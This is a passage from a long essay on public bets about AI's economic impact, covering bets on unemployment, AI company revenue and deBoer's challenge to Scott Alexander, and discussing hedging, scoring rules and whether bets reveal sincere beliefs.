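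The bettors describe 20% as the implied probability of fast growth, though it is only the break-even point between the two sides. Tabarrok, known for calling a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he thought neither side was bluffing and that he would side with Moll. If the bet between Caplan and Karnofsky needs a backup judge, it may go to Tabarrok, who has publicly doubted explosive growth, though over a shorter period than that bet covers.

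### Unemployment above 8% in 2027

Grilo also bet on US unemployment. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) records the terms that he and Manheim agreed on 19 May 2025. (The company Good Judgment gives the title "superforecaster" to its most accurate forecasters.) If the monthly US unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo donates $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. To break even on average, Grilo needs at least a two-thirds chance of winning and Manheim at least a one-third chance.

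The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). With a labour force of 170.5 million, a rate of 8% would mean nearly seven million more unemployed people, on average, over 2027. Because the bet uses the average for the year, a late surge might not be enough. If the rate rose steadily from 4% at the end of 2026, it would have to pass 11% by December 2027 to average 8%.

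Thomas Kwa, commenting on the bet, thought there was too little time for unemployment to exceed 8%. He argued that robots would still be too limited to take over most physical work by 2027, and that AI companies could afford to keep staff they no longer needed. Reaching 8% would require so many people to lose their jobs that they couldn't find others, even during an AI boom. He thought 2029 might be different, but when Grilo offered him the same odds for that year, he declined because he had no strong view.

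Grilo and Manheim take the rate from FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A reader asked what would happen if the data became unreliable. Grilo said the bet would stand as long as FRED reported a rate. Manheim preferred to find an arbiter or call the bet off if the government stopped collecting the data for political reasons. Grilo was willing to do so if they both agreed that the figures had changed significantly.

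### A crash defined by revenue

In April 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who wants tighter restrictions on AI companies, looked for someone to bet against an AI market crash within a year. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (Remmelt, 2025), he offered to pay $3,125 if there was no crash and asked for $25,000 if there was. He said the odds implied a 12.5% chance of a crash, but the bet breaks even at 11%. When asked why he was offering such poor odds, he said he wanted to profit. He had earlier guessed that a crash that year was 40% likely, though he expected to lower the figure once he had precise criteria.

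He admitted that he found a crash hard to define. Marcus Abramovitch, who thought Ellen was wrong, offered to work out the terms, and they agreed on $5,000 from Ellen against $25,000 from Abramovitch. Ellen wins if at least two of these things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, reports less than $8.5 billion of data centre revenue for any quarter from the third of 2025 to the fourth of 2026.

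Ellen can no longer win. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Bloomberg that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was almost three times as much as a year earlier, so the third quarter of 2025 alone brought in about twice the $1.6 billion threshold for the whole year. Because those two conditions cannot be met, the Nvidia condition no longer matters. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 13 times the threshold.

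The thresholds were very low for companies growing this fast. Anthropic's growth rate for 2025 implies that its 2024 revenue was about $386 million, so its 2025 revenue would have been below $400 million only if it had barely grown. By the start of 2025, its sales were running at about $1 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

Revenue is also a strange measure of a market crash, because share prices and investment can collapse while customers keep paying. Ellen was originally worried about investment. In an August 2024 comment on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, he gave at least an 80% chance that AI investment and share prices would fall sharply within five years and stay down for at least three months. He didn't think the industry could sustain spending more than $600 billion a year. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion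 in the first nine months of 2026 wouldn't have counted towards a crash under the bet's terms. Much of that loss came from changes in the value of financial contracts, so it isn't a good measure of the business either. Losing the bet does little to refute Ellen's longer forecast, which runs until August 2029.

### Which side has a hedge

A hedge is a bet that pays out when the bettor would otherwise be worse off, and bets on the economy often work this way for one side. Manheim said his bet was an effective hedge because the money would be worth more to him if he was right. If he values a dollar twice as much when unemployment is high, he breaks even at a 20% chance of winning rather than 33%. But Grilo would send the money to a charity, so it wouldn't help Manheim with his own expenses. The bet still works as a hedge if charities are short of money in a recession, or if Manheim would otherwise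 have made the donation himself.

Ellen similarly planned to give his winnings to people who could campaign for restrictions on AI companies while the companies were weak. He also thought such campaigns would be harder to fund if the whole economy had crashed. If a dollar would do twice as much good after a crash, his break-even probability falls from 17% to 9%.

The growth bets are a hedge for the sceptics, Moll and Ho. They would pay if growth is explosive, when they would probably be richer, and win money if it stays ordinary. If a dollar would be worth half as much to everyone after explosive growth, the break-even probability rises from 20% to 33% for both sides. Ho could then sensibly accept while giving explosive growth a 30% chance, but Albanie would need to think it more than 33% likely. MacAskill's position is different because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working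 on AI safety or other threats to humanity, so MacAskill has to judge how useful the charity's work would be after explosive growth.

Karnofsky would win his bet after either a boom or a collapse in world output. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and his income follows world output, he would value money much less after a boom than after a collapse. If the alternative is steady 3% growth, he would need a 31% chance of winning to justify the bet if he expected only a boom, and about 5% if he expected only a collapse. But a disaster that halved world output might well kill one of the bettors, which would cancel the payment.

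Caplan points out that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right, so he and Barnett promised shares in the S&P 500 index instead of fixed sums. If Barnett loses, he owes whatever $500 of shares bought in July 2023 has become. Caplan owes the same for $2,000 if he loses. If shares are worth three times as much after explosive growth as they would be otherwise, and a dollar is worth a third as much, the two effects cancel and Barnett's threshold stays at 20%. Moll's bet lacks this protection because it adjusts the payments only for consumer prices.

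### Does a bet need a clear edge?

Manheim described his bet as "pretty close to fair" by his own forecast and mainly wanted to put his unusually pessimistic views on record. Dan Keys, another commenter, would rather see people make bets that they expect to be very profitable. He worried that people who admire betting become so eager to bet that they accept odds at which they expect to gain almost nothing, and that observers learn less from such bets. Kwa agreed and thought Manheim should have got at least 3 to 1, which would have been closer to the midpoint between the two forecasts.

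Ellen and Abramovitch meet Keys's standard easily. They put the chance of a crash at about 25% and 4%. Ellen therefore expected to gain

0.25 × 25,000 − 0.75 × 5,000 = $2,500,

and Abramovitch expected to gain

0.96 × 5,000 − 0.04 × 25,000 = $3,800.

Together these come to $6,300, which is the $30,000 pot multiplied by the 21-point gap between their forecasts. The same formula applies to any unfunded bet in which both sides value money equally in every outcome. Changing the odds while keeping the pot the same moves expected gains from one side to the other but doesn't change the total. If both bettors have a large edge relative to the pot, their forecasts must be far apart, but forecasts can also be far apart when one bettor has almost all the edge. Manheim's bet could still reflect a large disagreement if Grilo thought high unemployment very unlikely.

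As in any bet, the terms alone show at most that 17% lies between the two forecasts. We can calculate each man's edge only because both also stated their forecasts. Manheim also gave information beyond the terms when he called 2 to 1 close to fair, which indicated a probability of about a third. An outsider could not have inferred his forecast that precisely from his accepting generous odds.

Keys's argument is stronger when observers doubt what a bettor says. When a bettor has almost no edge, a small side benefit can determine whether they bet. If having his views on record were worth $200 to Manheim, he could accept with a 27% chance of winning. The same $200 would lower the chance Ellen needed only from 17% to 16%, because his stake is five times as large. If Ellen had secretly agreed with Abramovitch that a crash was only 4% likely, his bet would have cost him an expected $3,800. If Manheim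 had secretly put his own chance of winning at 4%, his bet would have cost him an expected $880.

If people bet only when they expected to gain at least half their stake, observers could infer more from each bet. By accepting, Ellen would then have shown that he thought a crash was at least 25% likely. But Manheim would have needed a 50% chance of winning, so he would have turned down the odds he was offered.

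A clear edge also doesn't guarantee that the result will be strong evidence about whose forecast was better. No crash is 1.28 times as likely on Abramovitch's forecast as on Ellen's, so an observer who gave the two forecasts equal weight beforehand should now give Abramovitch's 56%. If Grilo had put the chance of high unemployment at 5% and Manheim had put it at a third, a year with unemployment below 8% would raise the weight on Grilo's forecast from 50% to 59%, even though Manheim had almost no edge.

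Manheim's reason for betting is therefore good enough if people believe his stated forecast, which the written terms make easy to check later. If they don't believe it, a larger edge and stake matter more.

Kwa soon turned down a bet that he thought was probably profitable for him. He had said there was more than a 25% chance that world energy consumption would rise by 25% in a single year before 2035. Grilo offered to risk $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, which breaks even at exactly 25%. Kwa expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely, for example through options that pay out if real interest rates become very high. He also saw little reason to risk thousands of dollars when a few hundred would be enough to start a good discussion.

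### When the statistic moves without AI

Manheim's forecast was partly about AI and partly about recession and American economic policy. He reasoned that if AI companies kept doing well, AI would probably displace workers, and if they did badly, the stock market would crash. He could therefore win either because AI was powerful or because it disappointed.

To see what this does to the evidence, let f be the probability of rapid AI progress, a the chance that the statistic crosses its threshold if progress is rapid, and b the chance that it does so anyway. After the statistic crosses, the probability of rapid progress should be

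fa/(fa + (1 − f)b).

The table assumes that f is 20% and a is 50%.

| Chance of crossing without rapid AI progress (b) | Overall chance of crossing | Probability of rapid progress if it crosses | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 93% | 11% |
| 5% | 14% | 71% | 12% |
| 20% | 26% | 38% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

As b rises, the person betting on change becomes more likely to win, but a win is weaker evidence about AI. At 50%, the result provides no evidence about AI. The peak rule in Moll's bet keeps b low, because hardly anything in peacetime would raise US output per person to 15% above its old peak within a year. Karnofsky's upper threshold is similarly hard to reach without a new technology, but a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could halve world output.

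AI could also change the economy without moving the chosen statistic. In November 2026, unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. IBTimes UK notes that people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and that economists said retirements and tighter immigration may explain the smaller workforce. If AI put enough people out of work to push the rate to 8%, but two million of them stopped looking, the official rate would be only about 6.9% and Manheim would lose, even though just as many people had no job.

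Ellen ran into a similar problem while looking for someone to bet with. One reader thought a general stock market crash was more likely than Ellen's odds implied, given tariffs and the risk of recession. Someone also suggested comparing the fall in AI investment with falls elsewhere, so that the bet would depend on the economics of AI. Ellen saw no need to exclude a general downturn, because he wanted money for campaigners whenever AI companies were weak, and a recession could weaken them too.

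## DeBoer's challenge to Scott Alexander, and whether bets show what people believe

A bet on one economic statistic can miss a change that shows up in another. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer tried to cover the whole economy. He offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy within three years. DeBoer would win only if all 17 conditions he listed held on 14 February 2029. Alexander wanted a later date, and the two don't appear to have agreed on a bet. Their exchange revived an old argument about whether people who decline to bet believe what they say.

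### Seventeen conditions

DeBoer gave two reasons for choosing Alexander in his offer, which a reader quoted on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had put his name to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and he took a strong interest in prediction markets. DeBoer named no odds, so the bet was presumably at even money, with a break-even probability of 50% for each man.

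In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes deBoer as saying that he uses economic statistics because people can endlessly redefine terms like AGI. DeBoer argued that if AI were as revolutionary as its promoters claim, it should cause widespread job losses, an explosion in productivity or collapsing wages. The table lists ten of his conditions and the probabilities traders gave them in April 2026 in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

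| What must be true for deBoer to win | Traders' estimate |
|---|---|
| No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Labour productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has not fallen by more than 45% | 85% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
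| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35% | 87% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| The median real wage in computing and mathematics has not fallen by more than 60% | 92% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |

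The other seven concern inflation, profit margins, the largest companies' share of the stock market, the extra pay graduates earn, and the distribution of income and wealth.

Most of the limits are very wide. To breach its limit, unemployment would have to more than quadruple from its 2026 level of about 4%, putting roughly 24 million more people out of work. A commenter under Kling's essay, evidently deBoer, defends the figure. He says that unemployment had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that another such disaster wouldn't breach.

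The wide limits also mean that deBoer could win even if the world changed a great deal. Growth of 35% in three years is 10.5% a year, which would astonish most economists. The productivity condition is tighter, at about 6.3% a year over the same period.

### The chance that all seventeen hold

DeBoer loses if any condition fails. Traders in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 60% chance on 18 February 2026 and a 61% chance five days later. Kling also put his chances at about 60%.

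If the conditions were independent, his chances would be far worse. Seventeen conditions at 88% each would all hold with a probability of

0.88^17 = 11%,

and multiplying the 17 actual prices gives only 8%. But the conditions are plainly connected, since whatever pushed unemployment above 18% would probably also cut employment in offices and the income of ordinary households.

However strongly the 17 conditions are correlated, the probability that all of them hold can't exceed that of the least likely one, which is 71%. The traders' 60% is close to that limit.

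A single great shock wouldn't explain a figure that high. Suppose one shock could break all 17 conditions, and that they are otherwise independent. Traders gave the safest conditions a 92% chance, so the shock can be at most 8% likely. The chance that all 17 hold would then be only 31%. It gets near 60% only if the conditions fail in a rough order. A moderate disruption would break the job-category condition, a larger one would also break the productivity limit, and only an extreme one would break the inequality conditions.

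At these prices, deBoer has a 40% chance of losing. The job-category condition accounts for 29 percentage points of that, and the other 16 conditions together add 11. The comparison is rough because the markets use play money and the prices come from different weeks. However, the weakest conditions already had the same prices on Manifold in early March. One trader thought no condition except the job category had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Prices around 87% may partly reflect how little traders gain by tying up play money for three years to correct them.

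So the bet depends mostly on a condition that deBoer worded loosely. US statisticians divide jobs into 22 broad civilian groups and into more than 800 detailed occupations, and traders disagreed about which he meant. If each category independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years for some ordinary reason, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 2% with 22 categories and 55% with 800.

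Traders singled out interpreters and translators as an occupation that AI might soon halve. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one, because some occupational categories are so small. Kling thought deBoer had been rash to include it. Alexander could have won the bet on one small occupation even if the rest of the economy stayed as normal as deBoer predicted.

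### Alexander's counter-offer

*People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, an essay on the challenge, quotes Alexander's reply. His median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s", and he thought AGI might take a few more years to affect the economy so profoundly. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036.

DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, a retreat from a bold claim to a more modest one, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview. He was also responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who he said had predicted the loss of half of all jobs within a couple of years. (Amodei's best-known claim concerns half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.) If people believe such things, deBoer argued, 18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure.

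That is a fair challenge to Amodei, but Alexander's forecasts were much slower. In June 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* set them out. Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He then allows for a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and does half of all knowledge work within three years is

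0.25 × 0.25 = 6%.

One of deBoer's conditions could fail long before that point, so Alexander's chance of winning would be higher than 6%. But an even-money bet would have been worth taking only if that chance was above 50%, and his forecasts don't imply that. Refusing the 2029 date was therefore consistent with his stated beliefs. DeBoer had some reason to expect otherwise, given Alexander's part in *AI 2027*, though Alexander says he now mostly defers to later and slower forecasts from the group behind it.

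Changing the odds would have tested Alexander's view better than changing the date. If he had thought that at least one condition was 20% likely to fail by 2029, he could have risked $1,000 against deBoer's $5,000 and expected to gain $200. DeBoer would have expected to lose money unless he was at least 83% sure that all 17 conditions would hold.

"The same bet" for 2036 is also hard to interpret, because ten years of ordinary growth could exceed limits designed for three. Real GDP rises by 35% in ten years at 3.05% annual growth, and productivity rises by 20% at 1.8%. TBPN Digest gives productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025 and an average of 1.4% for the past decade. Under the original limits, Alexander could win because of a decade of good economic growth that had little to do with AI. His reply was therefore an invitation to negotiate new limits, and a refusal to negotiate wouldn't prove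 much about deBoer either.

Readers had the same problem when they turned Alexander's June forecasts into bets. One argued on Astral Codex Ten that if AGI is 25% likely by 2027, Alexander should accept 3 to 1 odds on a collapse in knowledge-work employment by the end of that year. Others replied that AI may be able to do a job before it is used to do it. By the arithmetic above, the chance that AI will be doing half of these jobs even by 2030 is only 1 in 16, which calls for odds of 15 to 1. Another commenter offered to risk $10 against $10,000 that unemployment among college graduates, then about 3%, would be above 20% at the end of 2027. Anyone who saw more than a 0.1% chance of that could sensibly make the offer, so it shows almost nothing about the commenter's forecast.

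### A 60% forecast without a date

An earlier argument on the Effective Altruism Forum involved a similar gap. In *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave about 60% odds to the kind of growth that *AI 2027* describes, with GDP rising by well over 10% a year and maybe by more than 100%. A critic asked whether he would bet money on any prediction about the years before 2028. Bentham's Bulldog was less sure about those years, but offered to bet that US growth would reach 10% in at least one of the next 15 years.

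The critic found this absurdly timid for someone who expected an explosion. He thought the possible explanations were that the author was extremely risk-averse, didn't believe what he was writing, or had left out the fine print.

The author's answer supported the last of these. He said that the *AI 2027* team disagreed about dates, that he wouldn't be shocked if the explosion took a decade or so, and that he put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%. He also denied having predicted a 95-trillion-fold increase in AI research capacity, saying he had used the figure only to illustrate exponential growth.

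His offer is consistent with his forecast. If his 60% were spread evenly over 15 years, only 20 percentage points would fall in the first five, and he would be right to refuse an even-money bet on that period. But readers couldn't have known this from the original claim, and they could easily have taken "soon" to mean the dates in *AI 2027*. Demanding a bet exposed the missing date within a few comments, although nobody staked anything. The critic then asked for the lowest probability of 10% growth in 2029 that the author found plausible. An answer would have been even more useful, because "below 50%" covers both 5% and 45%.

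### A tax on bullshit

The best-known defence of such challenges dates from the 2012 American election. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning. The television host Joe Scarborough called Silver a joke and insisted that the race was 50-50. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver offered to bet $1,000 on Obama, and later $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, rebuked him.

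The economist Alex Tabarrok took Silver's side in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). He thought the editor had treated betting as unseemly without giving an argument against it. He saw putting money behind one's words as a time-honoured principle of integrity. His point is that pundits would make fewer careless claims if being wrong cost them money, just as people do less of something when it is taxed.

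Silver's offer wasn't a good test of Scarborough's sincerity. Someone who thinks a race is 50-50 expects to gain nothing from a bet at even money, so he has no reason to accept. Odds that implied a 62% chance of an Obama victory would have given both men a reason to bet. Silver's willingness to bet at even money showed only that he thought Obama's chance was above 50%.

Tabarrok also made a more elaborate proposal, quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*. The newspaper would choose a side at random, bet part of Silver's salary on it at the odds his model implied, and tell him which side only after the election. He would then have no reason to favour either candidate, but would care a lot about being accurate.

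If the amount at risk is fixed, this scheme rewards exaggeration. Suppose Silver thought Obama was 75% likely to win but published 95%. Betting $1,000 on Obama at those odds would win only $53, and he would expect to lose about $210. But betting $1,000 against Obama would win $19,000, and he would expect to gain $4,000. With an equal chance of either bet, he would expect to gain about $1,900 by exaggerating and nothing by forecasting honestly. De Finetti's older rule avoids this by letting an opponent choose the side. The opponent would bet against Obama and leave Silver with the bet on Obama, which he expects to lose money on.

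### Bets as part of a portfolio

The economist Noah Smith accepted much of the case for betting, but in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) he argues that a person's bet may not reveal their beliefs, because they may accept it for how it fits with the rest of their portfolio. People often judge a risky asset on its own when they should consider how it affects everything they own, and Smith argues that people who demand bets make this mistake.

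Consider an investor whose savings will be worth $300,000 if AI booms and $50,000 if it doesn't. If she values money on a logarithmic scale, an extra dollar is worth six times as much to her without a boom. With q as her probability of a boom, she should accept a small even-money bet against it whenever

(1 − q)/50,000 > q/300,000,

that is, whenever q is below 6/7, or 86%. She could think a boom 80% likely and still bet that it won't happen. An observer who read the bet as her forecast would get her opinion backwards.

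Making the bet smaller doesn't solve this, because the comparison depends on what one more dollar is worth in each outcome. The better reply to Smith is that an investor with $300,000 at risk has little use for a $100 bet with a blogger, and she could reduce her risk more cheaply by selling some shares. Few of the people who bet publicly on AI seem to be hedging their savings, though Manheim valued his bet partly as a hedge. Alexander may own shares too, and deBoer's bet would tend to pay him when a boom had already made him richer or when a collapse had made him poorer. It's hard to know how those effects balance.

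Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, doubted the motives of people who demand bets. In July 2013, as Caplan reported on Econlib, Cowen described their position as a preference for seeing others get their comeuppance. Caplan denied this and pointed to his "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises never to shame a losing opponent, because a loser has more honour than people who only talk. He defended the simpler claim that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right.

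Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, conceded to Cowen that bettors also gain pride from betting, but still thought that bets tax bullshit. If bettors gain more than money, the odds they accept may not match their beliefs. In 2016, a commenter on Econlib asked why the journalist Steven Pearlstein had bet with Caplan at far worse odds than an anonymous market would have given him, and concluded that betting with Caplan must have some value beyond the money, much as casino customers pay for entertainment. Colbourn wanted publicity for his cause, and Manheim wanted his views on record. If the side benefit is large enough, a bet can even encourage bullshit.

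### Belief without betting

Philosophers have a more basic objection to equating beliefs with bets. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything that might happen. He can think rain is more likely than not, but no prize would persuade him to bet on it. If a degree of belief were just a disposition to bet, the monk would have no degrees of belief.

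Defining degree of belief through preferences more generally also fails, they argue, because the monk has no preferences either. They also discuss the older worry that offering a bet can change a person's opinion, or the situation the opinion is about. They conclude that philosophers should treat degree of belief as a basic concept and stop trying to define it through behaviour.

The argument succeeds against de Finetti's definition but is weaker against Tabarrok, because a bet can be evidence of a belief without being the belief, at least when the bettor cares about money. The monk example shows that inferring belief from betting always requires an assumption about what the person wants. Kokotajlo's refusal to bet on superintelligence is a real case, since he cared about money but expected to have little use for it after winning.

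### When a willing opponent is a warning

Someone who offers a bet should also ask why anybody would accept it. The classic statement of this worry is *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey. Suppose that traders start from the same probabilities, have already made every trade worth making, and then receive different private information. Milgrom and Stokey proved that this information alone can't lead them to trade again, provided that they are rational, dislike risk and all know that everyone finds the trade acceptable.

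In a bet between two people, one person's gain is the other's loss. Each should infer from the other's willingness to bet that the other has information favouring the opposite side, and should revise their own forecast. If both keep doing this, no terms remain on which both expect to profit.

Suppose a believer puts a milestone at 60% and offers an even-money bet to an engineer who works on the technology. She thinks that such an engineer would accept 30% of the time if the milestone is going to arrive and 80% of the time if it isn't. Once he accepts, her probability should be

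(0.6 × 0.3)/(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 36%.

She needed a 50% chance of winning to break even, so his acceptance means she should now regret a bet she liked when she offered it. If she makes the offer to thousands of forum readers, the person who accepts may be the one who knows most about the subject, or just the one with the most extreme opinion.

Yet people do bet on AI, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail, most likely the common starting point. Caplan and Karnofsky had both read plenty about AI and economic history, and they still disagreed about how much we can learn from the past about machines that can replace workers. Karnofsky would have learned little from Caplan's acceptance that he couldn't have learned from Caplan's blog. He should learn more when a stranger with relevant expertise accepts at once.

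For the same reason, it can be sensible to refuse a bet because the other person is eager to make it. Caplan had a long record of winning bets, so anyone he challenged had reason to wonder what he had noticed about the terms.

### Experiments that pay for probabilities

Economists have tried to design payments that reward people for reporting what they believe. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports a probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If the person believes the probability is p, their expected payment is highest when r equals p. Unlike a bet, the rule is supposed to reveal the person's actual forecast, and it requires no opponent.

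In *Eliciting Beliefs* (2013), Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich used theory and an experiment to study how people who dislike risk report their beliefs under scoring rules. Larger payments, a financial stake in the event, and the chance to hedge with another decision can each distort the reports. These distortions are complicated enough that Armantier and Treich doubted whether scoring rules recover true beliefs outside simple settings.

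Suppose a person believes an event is 70% likely, values money on a logarithmic scale and considers only the money in the experiment. If the scoring rule pays up to $100, their best report is about 62%, because a report nearer the middle makes the two possible payments more equal. If they will also receive $100 when the event happens, their best report falls to 50%. They understate the probability so that the scoring rule pays more if they don't get the extra $100. An employee who owns shares in an AI company is in a similar position when paid to forecast the company's success.

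A newer rule, the binarized scoring rule, is meant to remove the effect of risk by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested it in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). They told participants the objective probability of an event and asked them to report it, so a truthful participant only had to repeat the number. In the working-paper version of the study, more than 40% of reports were wrong when participants had full information about the payments, and only 15% of participants reported truthfully every time. The wrong reports tended to be closer to 50% than the true probability was.

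Participants were more truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. In a separate test, people chose directly among the pairs of lottery chances available under the rule, and most didn't choose the theoretically best pair.

The rule helps explain this because it gives people little incentive to be exactly right when their report is already close to the truth. If an event is 20% likely, an honest report gives an 84% overall chance of the prize, and a report of 30% gives 83%. But the false report raises the chance of the prize from 36% to 51% if the unlikely event happens, and many people probably find that trade attractive. A public bet gives no incentive to be exactly right, since it only requires a forecast on the correct side of the break-even point.

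Payment seems to work better against posturing. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the parties tend to answer differently, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half, and paying people to admit that they didn't know reduced it further. Many respondents had apparently been giving answers that favored their party without believing them.

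Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) later found a smaller effect in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, a study that also let people search for information before answering. Payment narrowed the gap only modestly, and people kept choosing sources that favoured their party. The researchers concluded that most partisans sincerely believed their wrong answers.

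Both studies partly support Tabarrok, since money made people more candid. But the questions had known answers and the payments came quickly. A pundit who predicts mass unemployment can be sincere and badly mistaken for years before he loses any money on a bet.

### What a refusal shows

Supporters of betting sometimes treat a person's failure to accept a bet as evidence that they don't believe what they claim. In the 2013 debate, someone asked on Twitter why people who praise bets don't make more of them. According to Econlib, Caplan replied that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth". But if nearly everyone refuses, one person's refusal is weak evidence about what that person believes.

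How much an observer can learn about someone's sincerity from their response to a bet depends on how often sincere and insincere people would accept the same terms. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how the observer's estimate would change from a starting point of 50%.

| Kind of offer | Sincere people who accept | Insincere people who accept | Belief in sincerity after acceptance | After refusal |
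|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, awkward bet with a stranger | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Short, secure bet at generous odds | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Bet that brings valuable publicity | 30% | 15% | 67% | 45% |

DeBoer's offer was closest to the long, awkward bet. It had 17 conditions to check, including an ambiguous one, and a deadline that Alexander thought was too early. Alexander's refusal should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of his sincerity. It would have been stronger evidence that he was insincere if he had claimed to be 90% sure of mass unemployment by 2029 and still turned down an even-money bet on it.

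Well-known people also receive more challenges than they can consider. Dourado pointed out that Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as he did, and imagined that the constant demands were exhausting. Other people object to gambling on principle, or can't afford to lose. An observer can sometimes tell which reason applies by asking what change to the terms would make the person accept. Alexander named a later date, which gave readers more information than a refusal alone.

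Even when accepting a bet convincingly shows that someone is sincere, it can leave their forecast unclear. Marcus therefore warned readers not to infer his forecast from the odds he had accepted.

### Careers as evidence

People also act on their beliefs in ways that cost far more than a typical bet. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Nathan Helm-Burger wrote that he had left a well-paid job as a machine-learning engineer three years earlier to work on AI safety. He had also bet $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu. He described the income he had given up as tied up in "a bet against the universe", and said he therefore couldn't afford an impressive stake. He offered the writer Samo Burja $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years.

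If he gave up $100,000 a year, his career change had cost him 300 times as much as he could lose to Burja. That is strong evidence that he took the subject seriously, but weak evidence of how likely he thought AGI was to arrive soon. The move is worthwhile if that probability, multiplied by the value he places on the work if AGI does arrive soon, exceeds the cost of changing careers. At a cost of $300,000, the threshold is 10% if he values the work at $3 million, and only 1% if he values it at $30 million. Outsiders don't know how much he values it, and he may also just enjoy the work more.

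His small bet gives a far more precise figure. Risking $1,000 to win $100 breaks even at a 91% chance of winning, so he was either extremely confident that AGI would arrive within five years or willing to lose a little money to make his point. The second explanation is more plausible for him than for most people, because his career change had already shown that he would make sacrifices for the cause.

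Some sacrifices reveal beliefs about something other than dates. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He must have cared a lot about being free to speak. But he could have made the same choice whether his median date was 2027 or 2040, if he thought the company was handling a serious danger badly.
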